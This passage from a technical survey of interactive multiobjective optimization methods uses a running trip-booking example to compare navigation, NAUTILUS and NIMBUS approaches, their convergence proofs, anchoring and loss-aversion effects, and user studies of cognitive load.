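The office starts with everyone on B and asks for shorter trips, so the wish for cost stays at €220 while the wish for time falls from 8 hours. With the same scaling as before, each hour taken off the wish makes the average trip 0.55 hours shorter and €21.94 more expensive. Both bars move steadily until everyone is on D. After that, each further hour off the wish shortens the average trip by only 0.21 hours and adds €38.25, so the time bar moves more slowly and the cost bar faster while the office holds the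 same key. The office can see that the price of saving an hour has risen from about €40 to about €180, though nobody has had to state a price per hour.

This problem is linear, because both averages are weighted sums of the shares of travellers on each plan, and the only conditions are that the shares add up to one and none is negative. The solution therefore moves in a straight line until it reaches a corner of the frontier, so the program only needs to calculate the line's direction and the value of *t* at which it ends. Until then, it can draw each new screen with a few multiplications and additions. In the example, the solution reaches the corner at D when the office has taken 5.47 hours off the wish. There the share of travellers on B reaches zero, the share on E starts to grow, and the program calculates the next line. This technique, parametric linear programming, allowed a 1988 PC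 to keep the bars moving.

On a curved frontier, the rate of exchange changes at every point, so the program would have to solve a new optimization problem for every screen. Korhonen and Yu write that producing or even approximating a continuous path is usually very slow for nonlinear problems. Their version covers an exception, in which one objective is quadratic and everything else is linear. The typical case is an investor's portfolio, where the quadratic objective is the variance of the return. The solution still moves in straight lines between corners, and only the value of the quadratic objective follows a curve.

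Their numerical example also shows that the user has to watch the bars, because keeping a steady course doesn't guarantee that any particular objective will keep improving. The example has three linear objectives and a quadratic one that measures risk. At first, moving in a single direction improves all three linear objectives but increases risk. If the user keeps going, one linear objective continues to improve while the other two get worse, and further on the pattern reverses.

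Pareto Race shows only efficient solutions and does not suggest where the user should go. According to Korhonen and Yu, it needs no assumptions about how the user behaves.

### Computing a few solutions and filling in the rest

Pareto Navigator, published in 2010, brought this kind of movement to nonlinear problems. The program does the slow computation before the user starts, finding a fairly small set of Pareto optimal solutions and connecting them with flat surfaces, or with straight lines if there are only two objectives. The user picks a starting point and enters a wish. The program then moves along this approximation toward the wish, which again requires only linear programming. The user can change speed or direction at any time, or go back.

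The points between the computed solutions are estimates. When the user finds an estimate they like, the program uses its values as a reference point and solves the original problem with the achievement function. This step, called projection, gives a real Pareto optimal solution. If the user doesn't like that solution, the program can add it to the approximation and let the search continue.

Flat surfaces work well when the frontier has no dents. Suppose the five plans are samples from a timetable with thousands of possible trips for a single traveller. Pareto Navigator would draw a straight line from B to D, bypassing C, and show a 6.5-hour trip at a lower price than any real 6.5-hour trip. Hartikainen and colleagues introduce Nonconvex Pareto Navigator, whose approximation passes through every computed solution and contains no point that dominates another. It would join B to C and C to D,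 so the user could stop at C.

A frontier with dents can also have gaps. There may be no trips worth considering between 5 and 6.5 hours, but the user still needs a way to get from C to D. Hartikainen and colleagues bridge such gaps with artificial points that are slightly better than a known solution on one objective and much worse on another. With their parameter set to 0.1 and the objectives scaled by their ranges, a user leaving C would first see trips that cost €20 more and save about two and a half minutes. These trips are meant to be unattractive because they may not exist, and a larger parameter would make them look more attractive than they should. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that with these points added, the user can reach every Pareto optimal solution from anywhere.

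The user steers by setting targets and bounds, much as in NIMBUS. The wish then moves in small steps from the current point toward the targets and continues past them unless the user stops it.

Hartikainen and colleagues tried the method on a wastewater treatment plant with five objectives, including nitrogen in the treated water, power consumption and biogas production. Finding one Pareto optimal solution with the plant's simulator took about half an hour. They started from 195 solutions, and building the approximation took another 19 hours, all before the decision maker got involved. He then changed direction several times and saw the results in real time. Compared with the point where he stopped, the projected solution was better on three objectives and about 2.6% worse on power and biogas, and he accepted it.

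### Sliders that blend treatment plans

Radiotherapy planners have a similar problem. They want a high, even dose of radiation in the tumour and as little as possible in the organs around it. *Multicriteria optimization for managing tradeoffs in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Bokrantz, 2013) describes an interface with one slider for each objective. When the planner drags a slider, the other sliders move too, and the program updates a picture of the dose in the patient's body.

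The program does this by blending plans that it has computed in advance. A plan is a list of radiation intensities, *x*, for all parts of the beams. From *k* such plans, the program forms

blended plan = *λ*₁*x*₁ + *λ*₂*x*₂ + … + *λₖxₖ*

where the shares *λ* are zero or positive and add up to one. In a clinical system from 2007 that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, the program first computes one plan for every possible group of objectives, each time making the worst value in that group as low as possible. Five objectives give 31 such plans. It then adds others in between.

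Blending works because radiation doses add up. Half the intensities of one plan plus half those of another give the average of the two doses at every point in the body. An objective such as the mean dose to a kidney is then exactly the average too. Other objectives can do better than the average. Suppose a spot in the tumour gets 4 units too little radiation under one plan and the right dose under another, and the objective is the square of the shortfall. The plans score 16 and 0, which average 8, but the blend falls short by 2 units and scores 4. Bokrantz states the general rule for convex objectives, meaning those for which a blend never scores worse than the average:

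*f*(blended plan) ≤ *λ*₁*f*(*x*₁) + *λ*₂*f*(*x*₂) + … + *λₖf*(*xₖ*)

The program already has every score on the right-hand side. If it uses the right-hand side as a cautious estimate, finding the shares for a new slider position becomes a linear programming problem, which the program can solve while the planner is still dragging the slider.

The planner can also clamp a slider, which stops that objective from getting worse than it is now. The table shows the effect with three invented plans. Lower is better in every column.

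| Plan or blend | Shares of plans 1, 2, 3 | Kidney dose | Stomach dose | Tumour shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Plan 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Starting blend | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| Stomach slider moved to 12 | 0.63, 0.20, 0.17 | 15.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Same move, kidney clamped | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 14 | 12 | 3.8 |

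Without the clamp, the program lowers the stomach dose by accepting worse results for both the kidney and the tumour, treating one unit of either as equally bad. The clamp shifts all of that loss to the tumour. It protects what the planner has already gained on one objective, but another objective has to get worse for the next improvement, so the planner needs to watch the sliders that are still free.

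An assistant that books trips can't blend its plans this way, because half of plan B plus half of plan D is not a trip. A slider for travel time would have to jump from one plan to the next. Either-or choices, such as train or plane, create a related difficulty because each option has its own frontier. Nieminen describes patch navigation, a 2021 method designed for problems with a few such choices. It shows the best solution on each frontier in its own colour and lets the user switch whole frontiers on and off.

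### Starting from a bad plan

Every step along the frontier means giving something up. Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *NAUTILUS Navigator*, see this as a problem, citing psychological research in which people react more strongly to losses than to gains, find tradeoffs stressful, and become attached to good solutions they have already seen. A user who starts at D may therefore stay close to D, whatever else is available.

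The NAUTILUS methods, the first of which appeared in 2010, avoid this by starting away from the frontier. The user begins at the nadir point, or another point that is bad on every objective, and each step improves all the objectives at once. Only the last step reaches the frontier. In the original version, the user chooses the number of steps and indicates, by ranking or percentages, how much each objective should improve relative to the others. This brings back a kind of weight, although the user can change it after every step.

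NAUTILUS Navigator turns the steps into a continuous movement. Like Pareto Navigator, it works with solutions computed beforehand. The user enters a wish, the achievement function picks a target among the solutions that are still reachable, and the program moves toward it. If *r* steps remain, including the current one, then

new point = (*r* − 1)/*r* × old point + 1/*r* × target

By default, the program takes 100 steps to reach the frontier, at one to five steps per second, so an uninterrupted trip lasts 20 to 100 seconds.

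A solution is reachable if it dominates the current point. For each objective, the screen shows a band that runs from the best to the worst value among the reachable solutions and narrows over time. It also shows a figure for the progress made so far, but it doesn't show the current point.

Suppose the user starts at the nadir point, €520 and 11 hours, and wishes for €330 and 5 hours. The target is D. After 50 steps, the current point is €430 and 8 hours, which is €90 and 3 hours better than the start. Only B, C and D are still reachable.

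| Steps taken | Reachable plans | Cost band | Time band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | €180–520 | 4–11 h |
| 1 to 50 | B, C, D | €220–340 | 5–8 h |
| 51 to 75 | C, D | €310–340 | 5–6.5 h |
| 76 to 100 | D | €340 | 5 h |

The current point has improved at every step, so in that sense the user has sacrificed nothing. But the first step removed A, the cheapest plan, and E, the fastest. A takes 11 hours and E costs €520, which are the nadir point's values, so any step that improves both objectives rules out both plans. On the screen, the worst cost falls from €520 to €340, which looks like progress, while the best cost still available rises from €180 to €220. A traveller who would have been delighted with A loses it within a second, without ever having seen it as a plan.

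The bands also don't show which values go together. At the halfway point, €220 and 5 hours are both still available, but the €220 trip takes 8 hours and the 5-hour trip costs €340. On the frontier, the program would have asked the user to pay €120 more to save 3 hours. Here the program makes that exchange without asking, as first B and then C drop out. The user is spared the feeling of loss but also misses some of the information it would have given.

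The user can recover plans that have dropped out by clicking on an earlier part of the bands, which stays on the screen, to return to a moment when those plans were available. The user can also change the wish at any time or set a bound, such as 7 hours at most. Starting from a point worse than the nadir helps too. From €600 and 13 hours, with the same wish, A stays reachable until step 25 and E until step 30, which gives the user some time to notice them.

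*E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) presents a version for problems that are slow to compute, in which the user makes more choices. As Allmendinger and colleagues describe it, the user decides how many steps to take and how many points to see at each step, then picks a favourite from the points shown. If the user asks for two steps and three points, the first screen might show points halfway from the nadir to A, C and E.

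| Halfway to | Cost | Travel time | Plans still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €350 | 11 h | A, B, C, D |
| C | €415 | 8.75 h | B, C, D |
| E | €520 | 7.5 h | C, D, E |

The point toward A and the point toward E each improve only one objective, because each of those plans has the worst value on the list for the other objective. A user who picks the first point rules out E, and a user who picks the last rules out A and B. None of the three points is a trip anyone could book, so the user is choosing between directions. If the program showed the last column next to the values, the user could at least see which plans each direction rules out.

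## Whether steering converges, and on what

Zionts and Wallenius's program stopped at plan D once the user had declined to pay €180 to save another hour. This could mean that the search ended, that it ended at the best plan for this user, or that the user was content with D and understood how it compared with the rest. One of these can be true when another is false. NAUTILUS Navigator always ends, because its hundredth step reaches the frontier, but nothing in its design ensures that the plan it reaches is the user's favourite. And a user can be happy with B without ever learning that €120 more would have saved three hours.

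A proof that a method converges usually shows that it reaches the maximum of a fixed value function, or gets arbitrarily close to it. Korhonen and Wallenius distinguish this mathematical convergence from behavioural convergence, in which a person settles on a solution, and they treat premature stopping as a separate problem.

### What the proofs assume

The proof for Zionts and Wallenius's method is easiest to follow for the travel office that splits its trips among the plans. Each corner of its frontier (A, B, D and E) is the best choice for one range of prices per hour. If the office is at A and accepts the offer of B, an hour must be worth more than €13.33 to it. A is not the best choice at any price above €13.33, so the program never returns to A. Every accepted offer rules out at least one corner, so the office can accept three offers at most. Once it refuses every offer at some corner,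 no neighbouring corner is better, and in a linear problem that means no solution anywhere is better.

Any linear problem has a finite number of corners, so the search always ends, although the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This argument assumes that the user's value function is a weighted sum and that the user answers every question according to it. The original paper, *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, also considers concave value functions. A 1983 sequel, *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*, extends the method to pseudoconcave ones. These may curve, but any solution that no small change can improve is the best available.

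A curved value function causes problems for a program that stores answers as limits on a single set of weights, because such limits are only a linear approximation of the user's preferences (Ramesh, 1989). For example, a traveller may be willing to pay €50 to save an hour on a trip with four changes of train, but only €20 on a direct one. Both answers are honest, but no single price per hour fits them, so a program that assumes one will treat the user as inconsistent.

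Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg's method, from their 1972 paper *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, has a different kind of guarantee. Let *g* be the slope of the value function *v* that the program estimates from the user's rates at the current solution *x*, and let *y* be the feasible solution that would be best if the slope were the same everywhere. The user picks the best point on the line from *x* to *y*. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for the best solution *x\**,

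*v*(*x\**) − *v*(*x*) ≤ *g* · (*x\** − *x*) ≤ *g* · (*y* − *x*)

The last expression is an upper limit on what the user can still gain. If it is zero, the search is over, and if it is positive, the value rises at first along the line toward *y*, so the user can find a better point there. For a smooth function on a bounded set, these improvements are large enough to shrink the shortfall toward zero. The standard bound on the shortfall after *k* rounds is 2*C*/(*k* + 2), where *C* depends on how strongly the value function curves. Halving this bound takes about twice as many rounds. The search may approach the best solution without ever reaching it.

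People state rates imprecisely, and *The Effects of Errors in the Estimation of the Gradient* (1974) studied how this affects the underlying algorithm. The aim was to reconcile such methods with intransitive preferences, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the errors change the estimated gain from any move by at most *e*, the program's direction still leads uphill as long as *g* · (*y* − *x*) is more than 2*e*. Errors in the rates can therefore stop the search some way short of the best solution, but they don't send it far astray, provided the user recognizes the best point on each line.

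Pareto Race and the reference point method have no proof of convergence. Such a proof needs a quantity that can only shrink, such as the number of remaining corners or the distance to the best value. In these methods, the user can return to any earlier solution, and the program rules nothing out. The designers can prove that the user can always reach the best solution, but not that the user will reach it.

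Stronger assumptions about the user allow stronger proofs. Suppose a traveller values an hour at €50 and switches plans only for an improvement worth at least €10. With time included, A costs €730 and D costs €590, the highest and lowest totals on the list. The difference is €140, so the traveller can switch at most 14 times. The search therefore ends, but it ends at D only if the program offers D.

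Even a complete proof of convergence would settle little about practical use, because users need to understand the available tradeoffs well enough, after very few rounds, to be confident in their choice. Convergence is neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient for that. A guarantee about the fiftieth round does not help a user who stops after the third, and a user who reaches the best plan without seeing the alternatives has little reason to trust it. A traveller may also find D with two well-chosen wishes, even if no theorem guarantees it.

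### One wrong answer in ten

Proofs based on elimination also hold only if every answer is right. Suppose a program is looking for the user's price of an hour between €0 and €200, and always asks about the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers leave 1/1,024 of it, or about 20 cents. But if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of sessions, the program ends with a 20-cent range that doesn't contain the user's price.

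Early mistakes do the most damage. For example, a user might value an hour at €30, which makes B the best plan, but answer the first question by saying that an hour is worth more than €100. Even if the user answers the next nine questions correctly, each time saying that the suggested price is too high, the program settles just above €100 and books D. The same mistake would be harmless for a user whose true price is €50, because D is the best plan both at €50 and just above €100. People are more likely to make mistakes when the suggested price is close to their true price, where a mistake matters less, so assuming a constant error rate probably overstates the damage.

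A wrong answer when comparing two plans can also eliminate plans the user has never seen. *Generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius algorithm* (2004) explains that the method uses a linear stand-in for the value function to discard whole groups of options without showing each one.

A program that better tolerates mistaken answers gives each possible price a probability instead of ruling prices out. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that price would have answered this way, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the program starts with even odds that an hour is worth more or less than €40, the price that separates B from D, and an assumed error rate of one answer in ten. The user who values an hour at €30 mistakenly answers "more", and the probability of "less" falls from 50% to 10%. If the user later gets a question about the same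 price in another form, a correct answer brings the probability back to 50%, and a second correct answer raises it to 90%.

This tolerance requires extra questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable one. The program needs about nineteen such answers on average to learn as much as it could from ten perfect ones, even if it chooses its questions well. Some researchers also look for evidence in how people answer, as in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). A long hesitation, for instance, may mean that two options are about equally attractive.

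This kind of updating works well only if the mistakes are random. The people in Baron's questionnaire who judged a saving as a share of the price would make the same mistake each time. After three such answers, the program in the example would assign a probability of 99.9% to the wrong conclusion.

### Quick decisions and contradictory choices

Experiments can show whether people behave as the proofs require. Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had 72 management students choose a washing machine and then a home in Helsinki. The students used VIMDA, a program that applies the reference direction from Pareto Race to a list of options. The user states a wish, the screen shows the options that lie in that direction, and the user picks a favourite and then either changes the wish or stops. The program assumes only that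 people prefer more of a good thing, and it lets them return to any option they have passed over.

| | Washing machines | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 3 | 5 |
| Options on the list | 33 | 43 |
| Pareto optimal options | 22 | 24 |
| Average number of rounds | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Students who contradicted themselves | 23 (32%) | 13 (18%) |
| Final choices that no weighted sum can select | 42 of 72 | 4 of 71 |

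The students finished in about two rounds, even though many were looking for a flat at the time and knew the homes were real. Yet a good number contradicted themselves on the way. One student began with a $534 washing machine. The first screen included a $473 machine that took 65 minutes per wash and a $395 machine that took 76 minutes, and the student chose the $473 machine. When the $395 machine came up again in the next round, the student switched to it.

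In nearly all the contradictions, someone passed over an option and later preferred it to the one they had chosen. Two of the three researchers suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously, but when they tried the program, they were surprised to contradict themselves too. Only six students contradicted themselves in both problems, so there was no sign that a particular type of person chooses inconsistently.

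The contradictions may have more innocent explanations. People may pick an option provisionally while they explore, though Korhonen and colleagues doubt that anyone explores much in two rounds. They take more seriously the possibility that some students didn't care which of two machines they got and chose one only because the program required it.

The final choices also challenge the simplest proofs, which assume that users' preferences follow a weighted sum. In the washing machine problem, 42 students chose a machine that, like plan C, sits in a dent in the frontier. Twelve of the 22 Pareto optimal machines were of this type, so the students picked them about as often as chance would predict. A method relying on a weighted sum could not have led those students to the machines they wanted. The assumption held much better for homes, where only four students chose such an option.

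### Why people stop

The students may have ended their searches early because they had found what they wanted. This is plausible because each screen showed several options. The student who switched to the $395 machine had seen eight of the 22 Pareto optimal machines after two rounds. Fatigue is another possible explanation. Korhonen and colleagues reject it as a general explanation for why interactive methods end so quickly, but they argue more from theory than from measurements of tiredness.

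The NAUTILUS methods try to avoid triggering people's aversion to losses. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference outcome. In an interactive search, that reference may be the current solution, which would make people reluctant to leave it.

In the trip example, this effect could be strong enough to make the final plan depend on where the user starts. Suppose an hour is worth €50 to the user, and losses count twice as much as gains. Going from B to D saves three hours, worth €150, for an additional €120, so D is €30 better. But the additional €120 feels like a loss of €240, so a user at B stays there. Going from D to B saves €120, but the three additional hours feel like a loss of €300, so a user at D also stays. With all five plans on the screen, a user who starts at A moves to B and stops,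 while one who starts at C or E moves to D and stops.

This user never makes a contradictory choice. If the only complication is that losses count more than gains, each accepted move still leads to a plan that is better by the user's own weights on the objectives, so the user can't return to a plan they have left. Korhonen and colleagues produce a cycle by also assuming that a difference twice as large may count less than twice as much. In their example, changes in objective 1 count in full, changes in objective 2 count as the square root of their size, and losses are multiplied by 1.075. Higher values are better on both objectives, and the three options, renamed here to keep them apart from the travel plans, are X (0 and 1.5), Y (1.1 and 0.5) and Z (0.6 and 1.0).

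| Move | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 | How the move feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | +1.1 | −1.0 | 1.10 − 1.08 = **+0.03** |
| Y to Z | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.71 − 0.54 = **+0.17** |
| Z to X | −0.6 | +0.5 | 0.71 − 0.65 = **+0.06** |

(The table rounds the intermediate figures.) Each move feels like an improvement, but after three the person is back at the start. They give up a full unit of objective 2 in one step, which counts as 1 before the multiplier, and regain it in two halves that count as 0.71 each. If losses weighed more than 1.5 times as much as gains, the person would refuse all three moves. So loss aversion can explain why people stop early, but the contradictions come from the uneven way differences count, and strong enough loss aversion would prevent them.

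Korhonen and colleagues checked the theory against the home choices of the 45 students who had completed enough rounds. A model with separate weights for gains and losses fitted 39 of them, but an ordinary weighted sum would have fitted 19 of those equally well. The test was lenient because it fitted up to ten weights to about two rounds of choices and compared options only with the current solution. It therefore left out the student's preference for the chosen option over the others on the same screen, where most of the contradictions arose.

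The students were not willing to wait through fifty rounds for a good result, so Korhonen and colleagues want interactive methods to make most of their progress in the first few. This lesson for designers holds whichever explanation is right.

### Where the search starts

All the students started from the same washing machine, so the 1990 experiment could not show whether the starting point affects the final choice. Buchanan and Corner tested this in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), using a production scheduling problem with three objectives. They were looking for anchoring, the tendency of judgments to stay close to their starting point. The starting point had a significant effect on the final results when people used Zionts and Wallenius's method, but no significant effect when they used a free search method.

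Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' structure. Zionts and Wallenius's method takes people from a fixed solution through a series of suggested improvements, whereas free search lets them explore directly. The difference is weak evidence in favour of navigation, which has no convergence proof, over a method that has one. It is weak because a non-significant effect may still be real, and because the two methods differ in more than their starting points.

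The starting point can also affect people who are describing their preferences rather than choosing. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, 320 people did midvalue splitting, which means finding the level of an attribute that lies halfway in value between two other levels. The starting point changed the resulting value functions, and so the overall value of the options. Using an opposing anchor or removing anchors reduced the effect.

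Other remedies are less dependable. Sun and colleagues' review found that warning people about anchoring or rewarding them for accuracy often helps little, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. For interactive methods, Korhonen and colleagues recommend using several starting points and presenting the problem in several ways. An assistant could run one short search from the cheapest trip and another from the fastest. The user in the loss-averse example would end up with B and D, and the assistant could then ask about the difference of €120 and three hours between them.

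It could also start from a bad point, here the nadir point of €520 and 11 hours. Compared with that, every plan on the list is a gain or no change on each objective. B saves €300 and 3 hours, worth €450 to a user who values an hour at €50. D saves €180 and 6 hours, worth €480, and the other three plans are worth less than either. The user now chooses D, because there are no losses to exaggerate. This calculation supports the reasoning behind the NAUTILUS methods, but it assumes that users keep comparing plans with the nadir point. Once they start comparing new plans with the best one they have seen, they will again have losses to exaggerate.

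An assistant that proposes every plan also decides where the search starts and which way it goes. In a 2025 talk at *Advances in behavioral decision analysis 2*, a EURO conference session on operational research, Halstead and colleagues addressed how anchoring changes with who guides the interaction. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for interactive optimization, cautions that the solution a user selects may depend on where the search starts and the path it takes through the alternatives.

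### Testing with simulated decision makers

Experiments with people are slow, and nobody knows a person's true value function. A simulated decision maker solves both problems. The tester writes its value function, and so knows the best solution and can measure how far short of it the search fell. Testers can also repeat a session thousands of times with different starting points or more frequent errors. Simulation studies up to the 1990s gave substantial support to methods that estimate a value function and to methods that work from goals, but also showed that careless implementation can lead to very poor results.

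*Some issues in measuring and reporting solution quality* (2005) shows that the scores depend strongly on the tester's choices, including the value function, the weights, the number of objectives and the number of efficient solutions. The same plan can also score differently depending on the scale. Suppose a simulated traveller values an hour at €50 and ends up with B. On a scale from the worst plan on the frontier to the best, B scores 79%. If the scale starts at the nadir point instead, B scores 94%. If it also ends at the ideal point, which no plan can reach, B scores 65%.

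A value function is enough to answer yes-or-no questions but not to produce a wish. The tester has to invent a rule for producing wishes, so the test measures that rule along with the method.

Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, use neural networks for this. They choose a target solution and sort the objectives of many Pareto optimal solutions into classes like those of NIMBUS. An objective worse than the target should improve, one close to it should stay as it is, and one better than it may get worse. If the target were plan D and the current plan B, travel time should improve and cost may rise. One network learns to reproduce this sorting, and a second learns how large the changes should be. They add some random variation to the second network's training data to imitate imprecise human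 answers.

Yadav and Deb then used the networks to operate versions of STEM, NIMBUS, the satisficing trade-off method and GUESS, another method based on reference points. The tests covered eight problems with two to eight objectives, with four starting points for each problem and at most eleven rounds. A run succeeded if no objective needed improvement at the end.

| Method | Successful runs out of 32 |
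|---|---|
| GUESS | 26 |
| Satisficing trade-off method | 16 |
| STEM | 12 |
| NIMBUS | 12 |

The low score of NIMBUS is weaker evidence about the method than it may seem. Yadav and Deb report that some runs ended too early because the program stopped whenever two rounds in a row produced the same solution. This tends to happen when the networks' preferences keep an objective at its current value, which restricts the search so much that the other objectives can't improve. A person can respond by sorting the objectives differently. When the traveller at plan D offered one extra hour and got D back, they learned that one hour was not enough and could offer two, but a simulated user's session would have ended there.

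The simulated user also has a fixed target, so it can't discover halfway through that it wants something else. It has no aversion to losses, and it can't be satisfied with a solution or understand one. Researchers have to study satisfaction and understanding in people, usually with questionnaires. The ranking of the four methods has at least some support from human evidence, since Yadav and Deb note that experiments with people in the 1990s also found GUESS to be the most efficient method and easy to use.

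## How much effort steering asks of people

Yadav and Deb used neural networks as test users, so their tests did not include fatigue or confusion. A tired or confused person may stop early or settle for a plan just to end the questions, so a demanding method can lead to a worse choice.

Cognitive load is the amount of working memory a task takes up. Psychologists distinguish three sources. Some load comes from the problem itself, since a trip with five competing aims is harder to think about than one with two. Some comes from the presentation, as when an assistant lists travel time in minutes for one plan and in hours for another. The rest comes from learning, as when a traveller works out that saving the last hour costs far more than saving the earlier ones. A designer can safely cut the load that comes from presentation, but cutting the learning is riskier because users need what they learn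 to judge the plan they end up with.

### Putting a number on mental effort

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which a research group at NASA created for aviation. According to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, people rate a task on six dimensions just after finishing it. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, people also judge how much each dimension contributed to the workload. In the standard procedure, they compare all 15 pairs of dimensions and choose the bigger contributor in each.

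Suppose that after a session with a booking assistant, a traveller gives these answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more load.

| Dimension | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 1 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 |
| Frustration | 50 | 3 |

The raw score is 42.5 and the weighted score is 56.7. The raw score is lower partly because physical demand counts for a sixth of it, even though booking a trip takes no physical work. Researchers often skip the comparisons to save time. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) tested different versions of the questionnaire online and concluded that the full one gives more insight without placing an unreasonable burden on participants.

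Simulated users can't report their effort in a questionnaire, so their designers need another way to measure it. *ParetoChat* counts the solutions that its simulated user evaluates, on the reasoning that fewer evaluations mean fewer alternatives for a person to inspect. This count is a rough measure because it treats every solution as taking equal effort. A user may pick one of three trips in a few seconds, but spend minutes deciding what to ask for next after seeing a single trip.

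### What earlier experiments measured

Researchers have rarely measured this effort directly. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) surveyed 48 experiments and found only one that measured cognitive load and none that assessed the quality of the user interface. People made the decisions in 30 of the experiments, but 18 of those had only one participant, often one of the study's own authors. Experts in the problem took part in only four experiments.

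Wallenius's 1975 *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* was one of the earliest experiments to compare interactive methods using human participants. Eighteen business students and 18 managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company with three objectives. They used Geoffrion's method, where the user states tradeoff rates; STEM, where the user offers concessions; and trial and error, where the user enters the values they want. They then named their most and least preferred methods and rated aspects such as ease of use and confidence. Trial and error is a demanding baseline, since a formal method is hardly worth learning if people do as well by typing in numbers.

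Later comparisons provide some support for simple procedures. With GUESS, the method that did well in the experiments of the 1990s, people specify little more than desired values and limits. But most of these comparisons measured satisfaction, ease of use and time, which are hard to interpret on their own. For example, a short session may mean that the method was easy or that the person gave up.

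Comparing methods on the same people is also difficult because someone who has solved a problem with one method already knows the problem's tradeoffs when they start on the next. Researchers can vary the order of the methods to balance this out, but Afsar and colleagues point out that this takes many participants.

### Three methods and 164 students

An experiment at the University of Málaga avoided the problem by giving each person only one method. The 164 economics and business students, whose average age was 19, looked for a balance among economic, social and environmental objectives. They did this by starting from a bad point and repeatedly picking a favourite option (E-NAUTILUS), sorting the objectives by how each should change (NIMBUS), or typing in the values they wanted (the reference point method).

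The students heard about the problem and their method two weeks in advance and watched a tutorial video on the day. The questionnaire adapted parts of NASA-TLX. It left out physical demand and time pressure, which hardly applied, and added questions about tiredness, control, learning and confidence.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
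| Average time | 966 s | 844 s | 813 s |
| Reached the fourth round | 100% | about 55% | about 64% |
| Restarted from the beginning | 9% | 43% | 18% |
| Stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution | 78% | 91% | 71% |

On a seven-point scale, students rated their effort at 3.84 with E-NAUTILUS and 4.60 with reference points. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which means that many students in the reference point group still found their method easier than many in the E-NAUTILUS group found theirs. The higher rating for reference points is surprising because, according to Afsar and colleagues, specialists widely regard stating the result you want as one of the two least demanding ways to express a preference, along with picking a favourite. Typing three numbers is easy, but the students apparently struggled to decide which numbers would get them a better result.

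The E-NAUTILUS group took the longest and went through at least four rounds, yet it was the least tired and the least likely to feel that it had needed too many rounds. Counting rounds or minutes would have wrongly ranked E-NAUTILUS as the most demanding method. The time comparison is somewhat uncertain because the times include answering the questionnaire, which repeated three questions in the fourth round. All of the E-NAUTILUS users reached that round, but many of the others didn't.

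Frustration was lowest with E-NAUTILUS, at 3.51, and highest with NIMBUS, at 4.22. But the NIMBUS users were also the most satisfied with their final solution and the most convinced that it was the best available. This may be because NIMBUS makes people face the tradeoffs close to their final choice, which is unpleasant but leaves them surer of it. The high number of restarts suggests that students may instead have been frustrated because they didn't understand that they had to let at least one objective get worse. If so, clearer on-screen guidance could reduce the frustration without changing the method.

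Tulenvuo (2024), in *Developing a set of scales to assess interactive multiobjective optimisation methods*, reanalysed the answers to see which questions measured the same thing. The questions fell into three groups, which Tulenvuo named cognitive load, satisfaction and decision-making support. The groups were only weakly correlated, so Tulenvuo advises against merging them into a single score. How easy a user found a method is therefore a poor guide to whether they liked the result. Tulenvuo also notes that there is still no validated questionnaire for these methods, and that the three scales need further testing.

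The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the ranking. Each method had its own session, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the method. The questionnaire had more than two dozen rated questions, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could make one or two of them look significant. The methods also had different stopping rules. E-NAUTILUS sets a number of rounds at the start, although the user can change it, and eight of its users said they stopped because the rounds were over. They may have found the process less tiring partly because they knew when it would end.

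More seriously, the experimenters did not analyse the solutions that the students chose. Lower effort with E-NAUTILUS could mean that it supports people better, or that it makes some of the tradeoffs for them by dropping solutions without their noticing. To tell which, the experimenters would need to know how good each student's final choice was by that student's own standards, which effort ratings don't measure.

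### What the students learned along the way

The experimenters also asked whether the final solution resembled the one the students had imagined at the start. Only 26 of the 64 E-NAUTILUS users said it did, as did 17 of the 44 NIMBUS users and 7 of the 56 reference point users. Many had hoped for high economic and environmental values together but found that the two conflicted strongly. One student explained the mismatch by saying that the imagined situation wasn't real.

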